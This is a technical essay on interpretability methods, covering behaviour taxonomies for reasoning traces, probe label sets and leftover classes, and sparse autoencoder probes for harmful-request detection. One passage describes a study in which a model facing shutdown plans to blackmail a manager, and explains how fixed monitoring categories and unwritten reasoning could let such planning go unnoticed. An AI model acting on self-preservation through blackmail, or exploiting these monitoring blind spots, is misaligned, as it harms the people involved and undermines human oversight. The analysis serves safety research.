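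Both versions have another problem. Every position gets a class, so an unlisted behaviour helps train the vector of whichever class it is assigned to. Suppose some sentences in "Stepwise Analysis" show the model working backwards from the answer, and nobody has noticed. The vector for that class will be trained to produce both kinds of sentence, and the hybrid may recover the whole gap even though the taxonomy omits working backwards.

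The test also measures only accuracy on maths problems. A hybrid can still score 100% if it lacks a behaviour that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, such as remarking on a lapsed permission.

### When the choice of classes changes a conclusion

Adding classes can change what a study concludes even if the old classes were accurate. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o mark nine behaviours as present or absent in 15,282 responses from 15 models, some of which work with images. For each behaviour *b* they computed

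Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent).

Thinking models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express uncertainty much more often than comparable models without this training. But in the text-only models, the lift was only 12 percentage points for self-correction and 1 for hypothesis testing, and it was −14 for expressing uncertainty. From these nine behaviours alone, one might conclude that thinking models more often do things that hardly help, which would make their higher accuracy hard to explain.

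The scheme also includes seven failure modes, such as invalid inferences and factual errors. Nyandwi and colleagues use these to compute a recovery rate, the share of responses with at least one failure that still reach the right answer. On MATH-500, it was 41% for thinking models and 18% for the others. Among responses with a failure, those that contained self-correction were 39 points more likely to be right. Self-correction therefore seems to matter mainly after a failure, which the overall lift had obscured. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, thinking models recovered less often than the others (11% against 25%).

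The recovery rate is also flawed because it counts lucky guesses as recoveries. "Lucky guess" is one of the seven failure modes and means a correct answer from wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess is a recovery by definition.

Neither the list of nine behaviours nor the list of failure modes has a leftover label, because the judge only marks each item as present or absent. A behaviour outside the nine is therefore not recorded. The failure modes can be checked against the models' answers, since a wrong answer must result from some failure. When the judge found no failure, models were right 96% to 99% of the time, and the other 1% to 4% of responses contained an error that the list or the judge had missed. However, the judge also saw the correct answer and may have marked a failure simply because the model's answer was wrong, so these figures may overstate how well the list covers the errors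 that lead to wrong answers.

For some purposes the number of classes hardly matters. Belkhiter and colleagues use their classes to stop a model once it has probably found the answer. They track the ratio of constructive steps, such as restating the problem, to evaluative ones, such as verification, and stop the reasoning when the ratio falls. This uses 20% to 50% fewer tokens on standard tests at similar accuracy. When they merged the 13 classes into six, four, three or two, the trade-off between length and accuracy barely changed. Which classes they tracked mattered more. If they counted exploring alternatives as evaluative, the ratio could fall before the model had found the answer, and stopping then reduced accuracy.

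Belkhiter and colleagues rely on a broad shift between common kinds of step, which would appear under almost any sensible grouping. Nyandwi and colleagues, however, wanted to explain why some models do better, so they needed to know about the failures.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

Unsupervised methods are supposed to find behaviours that no one thought to define. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the activations at the end of each reasoning step in a small distilled model. To interpret it, they had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or "others". They also instructed GPT-5 to use "others" when it couldn't decide, so the class mixes steps that clearly do something else with steps that are unclear.

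Latents for reflection and backtracking lay close together in a map of the dictionary, while those for "others" were scattered throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this class contains a mixture of behaviours. They don't report what share of steps it covers, which makes their check on the labels hard to assess. Different annotation methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, but if 80% of steps were "others" and the rest were split evenly, annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 66% of the time.

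Their example of a newly discovered behaviour is confidence. They searched for the latents that most reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, and adding the resulting direction cut reflection steps on a set of competition problems from 91 to 34 and backtracking steps from 36 to 6. This is a useful way to control the model, but it isn't a clear case of discovery, because they had to decide beforehand to look for confidence, and the latents partly overlap with the regions for reflection and backtracking. Finding whatever else is in "others" would require separate searches, each for a target that someone had already thought of.

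Any scheme based on the text misses reasoning that a model doesn't write out, but this reasoning may show in the model's probabilities. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the written reasoning with the probability the model gives its final answer at each step. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, this probability jumps from 0.12 to 0.67 between two steps, while the text reads like a routine substitution of *x* = 3 into an equation. The study classes this as hidden reasoning. In another example, the model's apparent answer disagrees with its text for three steps and then matches it again, without any written correction. Bogdan and colleagues' scheme would probably label the substitution step as active computation and have no reason to use "unknown". The probability is only a proxy for what the model has worked out, and a substitution can legitimately settle an answer,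 so the jump suggests hidden reasoning but doesn't prove it.

A fixed scheme can give even a plainly visible behaviour an ordinary label. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies a scenario in which a model faces shutdown and can blackmail the manager responsible. The classes for maths problems fit poorly, so the researchers read more than 100 reasoning traces and built a new scheme. It includes leverage identification, for recognising information that the model could exploit, and self-preservation, for explicit references to survival. They could do this because they had chosen a scenario that invites blackmail and knew what they were looking for.

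Someone who monitors ordinary use has neither advantage. If a model started to plan blackmail once in a million conversations, nobody would have read 100 examples, and the annotator would have to use the existing classes. *Thought Branches* includes the sentence "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair", a threat meant to make him call off the shutdown. Under the scheme for maths problems, this sentence counts as plan generation, which makes up 15.5% of the maths sentences. A judge would rate the fit highly, and an "unknown" label wouldn't help, because the sentence is a plan.

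## What the label set of a probe leaves out

A probe can only assign the classes in its label set, whereas a human annotator who keeps meeting sentences that fit none of them can ask for a new one. Even a very high probe score therefore doesn't show what else the layer represents. Many label sets also include a leftover class, which affects both what the probe learns and how good its score looks.

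### "Outside", "miscellaneous" and "Other"

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and sorting them by type. CoNLL-2003, a widely used collection of labelled news text, has classes for people, places and organisations. A fourth class, "miscellaneous", covers other names, such as nationalities and sporting events, and every token that isn't part of a name gets the label "outside". The relation task from SemEval-2010, a competition in language processing, is to classify how two nouns in a sentence relate to each other. It has nine relations, such as cause and effect, and an "Other" class for pairs that fit none of them. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney et al., 2019) includes this task in its edge probing tests, in which a classifier has to predict a label using only the vectors for one or two stretches of text.

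Suppose that 83 of 100 tokens are outside, which is close to the real share in CoNLL-2003, and that 17 belong to names. A probe that always answers "outside" is 83% accurate, though its F1 is zero on every entity class. A more useful probe might give 12 of the 17 name tokens the right class, put one in the wrong class, miss four, and report names on three outside tokens. To get one score for several classes, researchers often pool the counts:

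F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If the pool includes "outside", every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so F1 equals accuracy.

| Score | Always "outside" | More useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 92% |
| Pooled F1, all five classes | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Pooled F1, four entity classes | 0 | 0.73 |

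Leaving "outside" out of the pooled score is clearly better here, and false alarms on outside tokens still lower it. But then no score depends on what the "outside" class contains. If the labels put job titles in that class, the results would be the same however well the model represented them.

"Miscellaneous" counts as an entity class, so a linear probe needs one direction along which nationalities and sporting events both score high. If the model represents each kind separately, the probe may do badly on the class even though the model has the information.

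The official SemEval score averages F1 over the nine relations and omits "Other", which contains about 17% of the examples. If the nine averaged 0.80 and "Other" scored 0.50 (invented figures), including it would lower the average only to 0.77. The 0.50 would still matter to anyone using the classifier on ordinary text, where most pairs of nouns have none of the nine relations.

### Learning a contrast with everything else

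The negative class of a yes-or-no probe is also a leftover category, since it usually contains whatever isn't positive. The probe may then learn only what separates the positives from the most common kind of negative.

Suppose someone labels 1,000 sentences to probe the office model for its representation of a lapsed permission. Of these, 20 concern a lapsed permission, 10 concern a valid one and 970 concern something else. A probe that responds equally to any mention of a permission has an AUC of 0.995. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half.) Among the 30 sentences about permissions, its AUC is 0.5, or chance. The overall AUC is still high because only about 1% of the negatives test whether the probe can tell a lapsed permission from a valid one.

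Real datasets have similar flaws. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. They removed these formatting differences and added harder negatives, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

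Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that fires mainly on punctuation and separates AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a single latent that reached an AUC of about 0.99 on three datasets, each meant to test for a different class of news story. One latent is unlikely to represent three topics, and they attribute the result to text length.

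In both studies the researchers found these flaws by looking at latents. This is a practical advantage of SAEs, but examining what an ordinary probe responds to can reveal such flaws too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An early worry about probes was that a flexible one might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout. The labels are drawn in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Because they are random, the model is unlikely to represent them,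 and a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The choice of measure affected the conclusions. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Selectivity exposes a probe that always answers "outside", since it would score about 83% on both the real and control tasks. But a probe that relies on question marks would look highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. A control task tests how much a probe can memorise, and a probe with little capacity can still learn the wrong contrast. Reporting the score separately for each kind of negative example is a more useful check for that problem, though somebody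 has to examine the negative examples first.

Nor does high selectivity show that the model uses the property. A layer may contain information that no later layer reads.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less prone to accidental contrasts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with topics ranging from grammar to the US state a place is in. For the main experiments they used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build each SAE probe, they took the activation on the last token of each text, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other methods on the raw activations.

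Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 datasets, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and then compared the two choices on test data. Choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever set of options was larger. When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance.

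They then tried conditions that might suit SAEs better, cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also generalised worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English prompts but only 0.64 in French ones, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

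The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over the whole text beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and selected between methods for both the SAE probes and the baselines.

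In one case, a latent did better than the labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from the label on a quarter of 1,000 sentences sampled from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical acceptability judgements. On those sentences, a single latent matched the majority vote most often, a 128-latent probe less often, and the raw probe least often. The more flexible probes had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes.

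#### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20, with 4,046 training prompts. Their hardest test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with types of jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safeguards) absent from training. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the hardest test set.

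The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. These results, together with other groups' negative results, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

Results elsewhere are more mixed.

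- *Beyond Liars' Bench* covers deception detection in Gemma 2 27B. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that latents mostly do as well as raw activations or slightly worse, except in some tests that put the model under pressure to cause harm.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether a model represents that a question is answerable. Raw probes win within a dataset, but neither kind transfers reliably to others.
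- *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) finds that taking each latent's maximum over the text beats raw probes.
- Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* reports that SAE probes did best at finding personal data when they trained on synthetic text and ran on real customer text. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

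Raw probes look like the better default for a property with good labels, and SAE probes may be worth trying when the labelled data differ from the data of interest.

#### What a deficit says about the dictionary

Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected to reading these results as a test of completeness. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, because either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to find it.

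A reader in the same discussion suggested a version of the first possibility, that the model may have its own concept of harm, close to the benchmark's but not identical. A latent that matched the model's concept would then lose points wherever the two concepts differ, while a raw probe is trained on the benchmark's labels. This fits the general problem with probes, since the labels define what counts as correct.

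Marks is right that a probe restricted to a few latents is a poor test of completeness. A probe on the whole reconstruction is a better test.

### How much of the deficit is in the error vector

A probe on *k* latents can fall short because the SAE lost the information or because the information is spread over more than *k* latents. If *A* is the test score of a probe on a given input, the deficit splits into two parts:

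*A*(**x**) − *A*(*k* latents) = [*A*(**x**) − *A*(**x̂**)] + [*A*(**x̂**) − *A*(*k* latents)].

The first bracket is the performance lost by dropping the error vector, and the second is the performance lost by using only *k* latents. A linear probe with weights **w** on the reconstruction computes **w**·**x̂** = **w**·**b**_d + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) (**w**·**d**ᵢ), so it can use every active latent.

Smith and colleagues trained such probes on the harmful requests. The table gives the drop in AUC relative to a raw probe.

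| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, dropping the error vector barely affects the probe's performance, so the failure of single latents there must come from the second bracket. On new prompts, performance drops substantially. The raw probe misranks roughly one pair of prompts in 1,000, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction misranks about one in 20. An SAE that passes a test on familiar data may therefore still have dropped information needed to detect a new jailbreak.

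Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is the most likely explanation, but the probe on **x̂** could also have learned a different direction that fits the training prompts equally well and transfers badly. One could test this by training a probe on reconstructions of the *new* prompts. If it scored close to 1 on held-out examples, the SAE would have preserved the information.

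Dropping the error can occasionally help. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) passes the output of an image-inspection system through small SAEs and leaves out the error. The AUC averages 96% of the original over 40 categories, and individual results on a second dataset include 85% and 110%. The 110% result suggests that the error vector contained something that made detection worse. These percentages overstate how much performance the SAEs preserve, because chance is an AUC of 0.5, not 0. If an AUC of 0.98 falls to 0.94, the system keeps 96% of the AUC but only 92% of its advantage over chance.

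#### A probe on the error vector itself

None of these experiments trains a probe on the error vector. Doing so would mean training separate probes on the raw activation, the reconstruction, the error vector, and the reconstruction and error vector concatenated, with the same labels and amount of tuning for each. When the raw-activation probe works, the results for the reconstruction and the error vector mean different things.

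| Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the error vector | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | The dictionary keeps the property |
| Good | Good | Both parts carry it |
| Poor | Good | The dictionary drops most of it |
| Poor | Poor | The property shows only when the parts are together |

A probe's good score on the error vector isn't enough to show that the dictionary lacks the property. If the reconstruction were 10% too short, the error vector would be **x**/10, and a probe could read everything from it that it can read from **x**. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation can also predict part of a real error vector. The side-by-side probe's improvement over a probe on the reconstruction alone is more informative.

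Labels can also correlate with how well the SAE reconstructs activations. A jailbreak with scrambled spelling probably produces a large reconstruction error regardless of its content, so one should check how well the error's length alone predicts the label. This check matters most when all of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones are strange.

Another test requires no new training. If **x** is an activation and **x̂** its reconstruction, the score of any raw probe splits into two terms, **w**·**x** = **w**·**x̂** + **w**·(**x** − **x̂**). One can then calculate how much of the average difference in score between the two classes comes from the reconstruction and how much from the error. This shows what an existing probe relies on, though another probe might work without the error.

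Some causal evidence suggests that error vectors carry task information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studies circuits and linear probes in Gemma 2 2B, using tasks such as subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Patching in the error nodes alone made the alternative verb form more likely, as if they contained information specific to the prompt. A reader commenting on the study proposed that the errors partly undo a distortion. On this view, the reconstruction gives later layers an input unlike anything in training, so they fail to compute features they otherwise would.

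Adding a dense channel beside the SAE can also reduce the second bracket. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, presented at ICML in 2026, does this with 24 directions in Gemma 2 2B. Probes on a few latents improved, and the number of dense latents fell by up to 84%. The latents apparently matched the labelled concepts better once they no longer had to represent dense structure.

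### Seventeen parts of speech

Most of these tests look for one property at a time. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) gave every token one of 17 tags, including X for words that fit no other part of speech. They labelled activations from layer 30 of Llama 3 8B on a corpus of about 250,000 tokens and trained a probe for each tag on an SAE's latents. For each tag, they then selected latents in order of weight, highest first, until 95% of the tag's training tokens activated at least one of them. Together, the 17 groups contained 498 of the SAE's 131,072 latents.

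A classifier that used only these 498 latents was about as accurate as one that used them all. Its scores varied widely between tags.

| Tag | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 24,563 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Noun | 29,289 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Interjection | 1,860 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Symbol | 281 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| X | 331 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

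The leftover tag, X, has the lowest F1 of any tag. The classifier used it about 2,100 times and was right about 290 times. Leaving X out would raise the average F1 from 0.81 to 0.84 but barely change the accuracy, because only 0.2% of tokens have the tag. The training may be part of the problem. The probes for single tags were trained with equal total weight on rare and common classes, and if this classifier was too, one X token counted as much as 88 nouns.

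The latents behind X suggest another reason. It took 82 latents to cover the 331 X tokens in the training text, but only 34 to cover the 29,289 nouns. On new text, the X group fired on only 73% of X tokens, while the other groups fired on 89% to 99% of theirs. We would expect both results if X tokens have no property in common and the latents match particular words that happened to be in the training text.

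Even the latents in ordinary groups often fired on words outside their group. The published rates imply that, on average, a noun activates latents from about three of the 17 groups, an X token from six and an interjection from ten. In simple test sentences such as "I see a dog", the groups had an average recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.19. A study of nouns alone could have reported that its latents fire on 95% of nouns and missed how often other groups' latents fire on them too.

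Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang. Accuracy was 0.54 on random labels and 0.88 on the real ones, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. A probe on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token without context, casts doubt on this because it also scored 0.88. Knowing the word is therefore enough to match the SAE probe, while a raw probe at layer 30 reached 0.92. The control task shows that the probe didn't merely memorise arbitrary labels, but it can't establish that the probe used context, because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech.

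### Erasing the probed property

Another way to study what a label set leaves out is to remove what it captures from the activations and examine the rest. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe, projected the activations to remove the probe's direction, trained another probe on the result, and continued until new probes did no better than chance. This can take many rounds, and each round also removes any other information that lies along the probe's direction.

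LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does it in one step. It relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if all classes have the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. With two classes, let **δ** be the difference between their averages, **μ** the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edited activation is

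**x**′ = **x** − **δ** · [**δ**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − **μ**)] / [**δ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**δ**].

The fraction measures how far the activation leans towards one class, and the formula subtracts that amount of **δ**. After the edit, the classes have the same mean activation. With five labels, such as the four entity classes and "outside", LEACE removes at most four directions from a space with thousands of dimensions.

If a new probe can still separate job titles from pronouns after LEACE has erased the five labels, the model represents a distinction within "outside" that the label set missed. Another test is to run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how much its predictions worsen. Elazar and colleagues did this with the earlier, repeated method in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) and found that a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions worsen when that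 property is removed. This effect needs to be compared with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

Erasing a probe's own direction may have little effect. In the discussion with Marks, a reader reported that directions from linear probes classified well but were useless for steering or ablation, whereas the difference between class averages worked for both. The formula is consistent with this because it uses Σ⁻¹**δ** to read the class but subtracts along **δ**.

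LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and this limitation is most serious for leftover classes. Suppose that along some direction half the tokens in "Other" sit at +1, the other half at −1, and all remaining tokens at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and a linear probe finds no difference between them. A probe that used the squared value would identify every "Other" token, and one that used the sign would split the class in two.

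## Ways to estimate what a taxonomy misses

Probing what is left after LEACE can reveal a distinction that a label set missed, but somebody has to think of the distinction first. Some statistical methods estimate how much is missing without identifying it. Others measure how much of a whole the named classes account for. The two kinds of result have different units and can't replace one another.

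| Question | Method | Unit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often will something new turn up? | Good–Turing estimate | New types per further observation |
| How many types has nobody seen yet? | Chao's lower bound | Types |
| How long is the full list of features? | Capture and recapture | Latents |
| Is another class worth having? | Description length | Bits |
| How much do the named classes account for? | Chained accounting | Share of variance |

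### Behaviours that haven't turned up yet

Suppose an annotator reads 5,000 reasoning traces and writes a free-form label for every behaviour it identifies. After the researchers merge synonyms, 15 behaviours appear in only one trace and 10 in exactly two. If the list keeps gaining behaviours that appear only once, it is probably far from complete.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem of estimating the probability that, after *n* draws, the next ball has a new colour. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is *K*₁/*n*, where *K*₁ is the number of colours drawn exactly once.

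Unlike a ball, which has only one colour, a trace can show several behaviours. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same formula works in this case, where it gives the expected number of new behaviours in the next trace, which can exceed 1. It works because taking a trace out of the sample removes the behaviours that only that trace showed. This is *K*₁/*n* behaviours on average, and adding a trace should gain about as many. Here that is 15/5,000 = 0.003, or about one new behaviour every 330 traces.

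Chao's lower bound, which the statistician Anne Chao derived in the 1980s, concerns the number of unseen types. It also uses *K*₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

unseen types ≥ *K*₁² / (2*K*₂).

In the example this is 225/20, or about 11. The bound follows from a standard inequality. If behaviour *j* is rare and should appear λ_j times in a sample of this size, the expected numbers of behaviours seen zero times, once and twice are Σ e^(−λ_j), Σ λ_j e^(−λ_j) and ½ Σ λ_j² e^(−λ_j). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

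(Σ λ_j e^(−λ_j))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ_j)) (Σ λ_j² e^(−λ_j)),

which is Chao's bound with expected counts in place of observed ones. The two sides are equal if all the behaviours are equally common.

The two results can give very different impressions of the same list. If the list has 60 behaviours and the average trace shows four, the listed behaviours make up over 99.9% of all occurrences but at most about 84% of all types.

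Both results also have sampling error. If three of the behaviours seen once had appeared one more time, 12 would have appeared once and 13 twice, and Chao's bound would fall from 11 to between 5 and 6. The Good–Turing estimate has a rough standard error of √(*K*₁ + 2*K*₂)/*n*, or about 0.001, if behaviours occur independently. They probably don't, since a model that checks its work is more likely to backtrack. Ayed and colleagues prove a much looser guarantee. With four behaviours per trace, the root mean squared error is at most 0.04, over ten times the estimate.

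#### Where these estimates fail

Very rare behaviours hardly affect either number. Suppose the model also has 1,000 harmful behaviours, each of which appears once in ten million traces. A sample of 5,000 traces would contain, on average, 0.5 instances of all these behaviours combined. Both estimates would barely change, though the list would be missing another 1,000 entries. Chao's bound would still be correct, but far too low to be useful.

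Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, prove that no estimator of what a sample misses can guarantee any relative accuracy for every possible distribution of types. They measure error relative to the true value because an estimator that always returns zero has a small absolute error whenever little is missing. A guarantee requires an assumption about how quickly frequencies fall among the rarest types, and nobody knows that rate for a model's behaviours or features. Their theorem covers observations with one type each, but a sample of traces contains just as little information about behaviours too rare to appear in it.

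Lee and Böhme seem to say the opposite in their title. They prove that the expected probability of a new type depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of types seen once, twice, three times and so on. But expected numbers are averages over many samples, and a researcher has only one. The estimator that follows directly from their formula has almost no bias but varies too much to be practical, so they used a search algorithm to find better ones. These have a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

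No estimator can count classes that the labeling method cannot record. If annotators must choose from a fixed list of 15 classes, each class soon has hundreds of examples. *K*₁, the number of classes seen exactly once, is then zero, and so is the estimate, however many classes the list leaves out. Free-form labels help, but an annotator can still hide a new class inside a common one, for example by describing reliance on a lapsed permission as "stating given data".

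Duplicate labels can also make the estimate too high. If five of the 15 one-off labels are rewordings of labels already on the list, Chao's bound drops from 11 to 5. If the sample contains 100 traces for each of 50 problems, a behaviour specific to one problem will seldom appear exactly once, and the estimate will be too low for problems outside the sample.

Ayed and colleagues tried their estimator on genetic variants, so its application to reasoning traces is only an illustration. One can also apply it to dictionaries by treating each training run as an observation of many latents. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment with nine SAEs, each SAE had about 11,500 latents with no match in the other eight. *K*₁ is then about 103,500 and *n* is 9, so a tenth SAE should add about 11,500 new latents. The formula doesn't distinguish features that the first nine missed from products of the tenth training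 run.

### Two dictionaries as two catches

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If both catches have 100 fish and 20 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the catches and *m* is the overlap. Two dictionaries of 100,000 latents that share 30,000 would suggest about 333,000 features in all.

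This calculation assumes that every unmatched latent is a real feature that the other run happened to miss. If some are training artefacts that will never be matched, the two runs' counts of real features are smaller. The estimate depends on the product of these counts, so it falls quickly as they shrink.

| Artefacts in each dictionary | Real latents in each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 333,000 |
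| 20% | 80,000 | 213,000 |
| 40% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 60% | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 70% | 30,000 | 30,000 |

If 70% of the latents are artefacts, each run has found every feature. The overlap is 30,000 in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row is right. Some of the shared latents may be artefacts too. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a latent's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its meaning.

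Unequal feature frequencies have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Suppose every run finds the same 30,000 common features, and its other 70,000 latents are drawn at random from 10 million rare ones. Two runs would then share about 30,500 latents, and the formula would give a total of 328,000 features, about a thirtieth of the true number.

Paulo and Belrose's results allow a rough test of the method. Two of their SAEs on Pythia shared 42% of their latents. If all features were equally easy to catch and no latents were artefacts, each run would catch 42% of the features, and the probability that eight other runs all missed a given latent would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The actual figure was 35%. Larger dictionaries should also catch a larger share of the features and so overlap more, but they overlapped less. The simple version of capture and recapture therefore doesn't describe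 SAEs, and the 333,000 isn't a reliable count of features.

A better estimate would need a separate measurement of how many latents are artefacts. One could draw 100 unmatched latents at random and check whether their labels predict activity on new text and whether removing them changes the model's output as expected. If 25 passed, roughly 17,500 of the 70,000 unmatched latents in each dictionary would be real. Each dictionary would then contain 47,500 real latents, and the estimate would be about 75,000. This would still be uncertain, because a real latent could fail the test if its label is bad.

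The test also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative, which here would most obviously be a network with random weights. If 20 of 100 unmatched latents from such a network passed the same test, the 25 would mean very little.

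### Charging a taxonomy for its leftovers

Description length turns the choice of a taxonomy into a question about the length of a message. Suppose you want to send a colleague some data. You can first send a list of classes and then describe each item by its class, which saves space if the classes fit. The total cost is

bits to define the classes + bits to assign each item + bits to spell out what the classes leave over.

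The last term in the description length grows with the remainder. Suppose a definition takes 200 bits, and each sentence outside the named classes takes an extra 50 bits to spell out. If a fifth of 10,000 sentences are in "other", they add 100,000 bits. A new class that covers 500 of these sentences removes up to 25,000 bits and adds only 200 for its definition. But a class for a behaviour that occurs in only two sentences removes at most 100 bits, which is less than its definition adds, so the shortest message leaves it out. Description length therefore favours common behaviours too, although a large remainder worsens it much more than it worsens an average rating of how well sentences fit their classes.

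Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. To describe one activation, you send the active latents and their strengths, which costs at most about

L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits,

where *B* is the number of bits per strength and *D* is the number of latents. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. The dictionary itself adds little per token if the message covers enough text. A public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376.

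They also consider the opposite extreme, in which every possible text of 128 tokens has its own latent and only one is active. They give 13,993 bits for this, but their formula gives about 2,006. The formula adds 7 to log₂ *D*, which is 1,999, but the published figure is the product of the two. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest code, though by much less than they report.

#### What the error vector would cost

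These figures leave out the error vector. Ayonrinde and colleagues only require the error to stay below a set tolerance. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because their SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are lossless.

One can estimate how many bits it would take to send the missing 7%. If the error has 7% of the variance in every direction, its entries are typically √0.07, or 0.26, times as large as those of the activation. Sending them with the same absolute precision takes about 1.9 fewer bits per number, so the whole error vector takes roughly 3,900 bits. That is nearly three quarters of the full message, which is then about 5,300 bits long, only 1% shorter than sending the activation directly.

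This is a rough calculation. A more efficient code for the latents would shorten the message, and lower precision would reduce the error's share of it. But if one direction has most of the variance, the SAE saves less in all the others. The SAE may still be worthwhile, because people can read its 1,405 bits but not the rest. However, "93% explained" is a poor measure of how much description is missing.

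#### When a new class pays for itself

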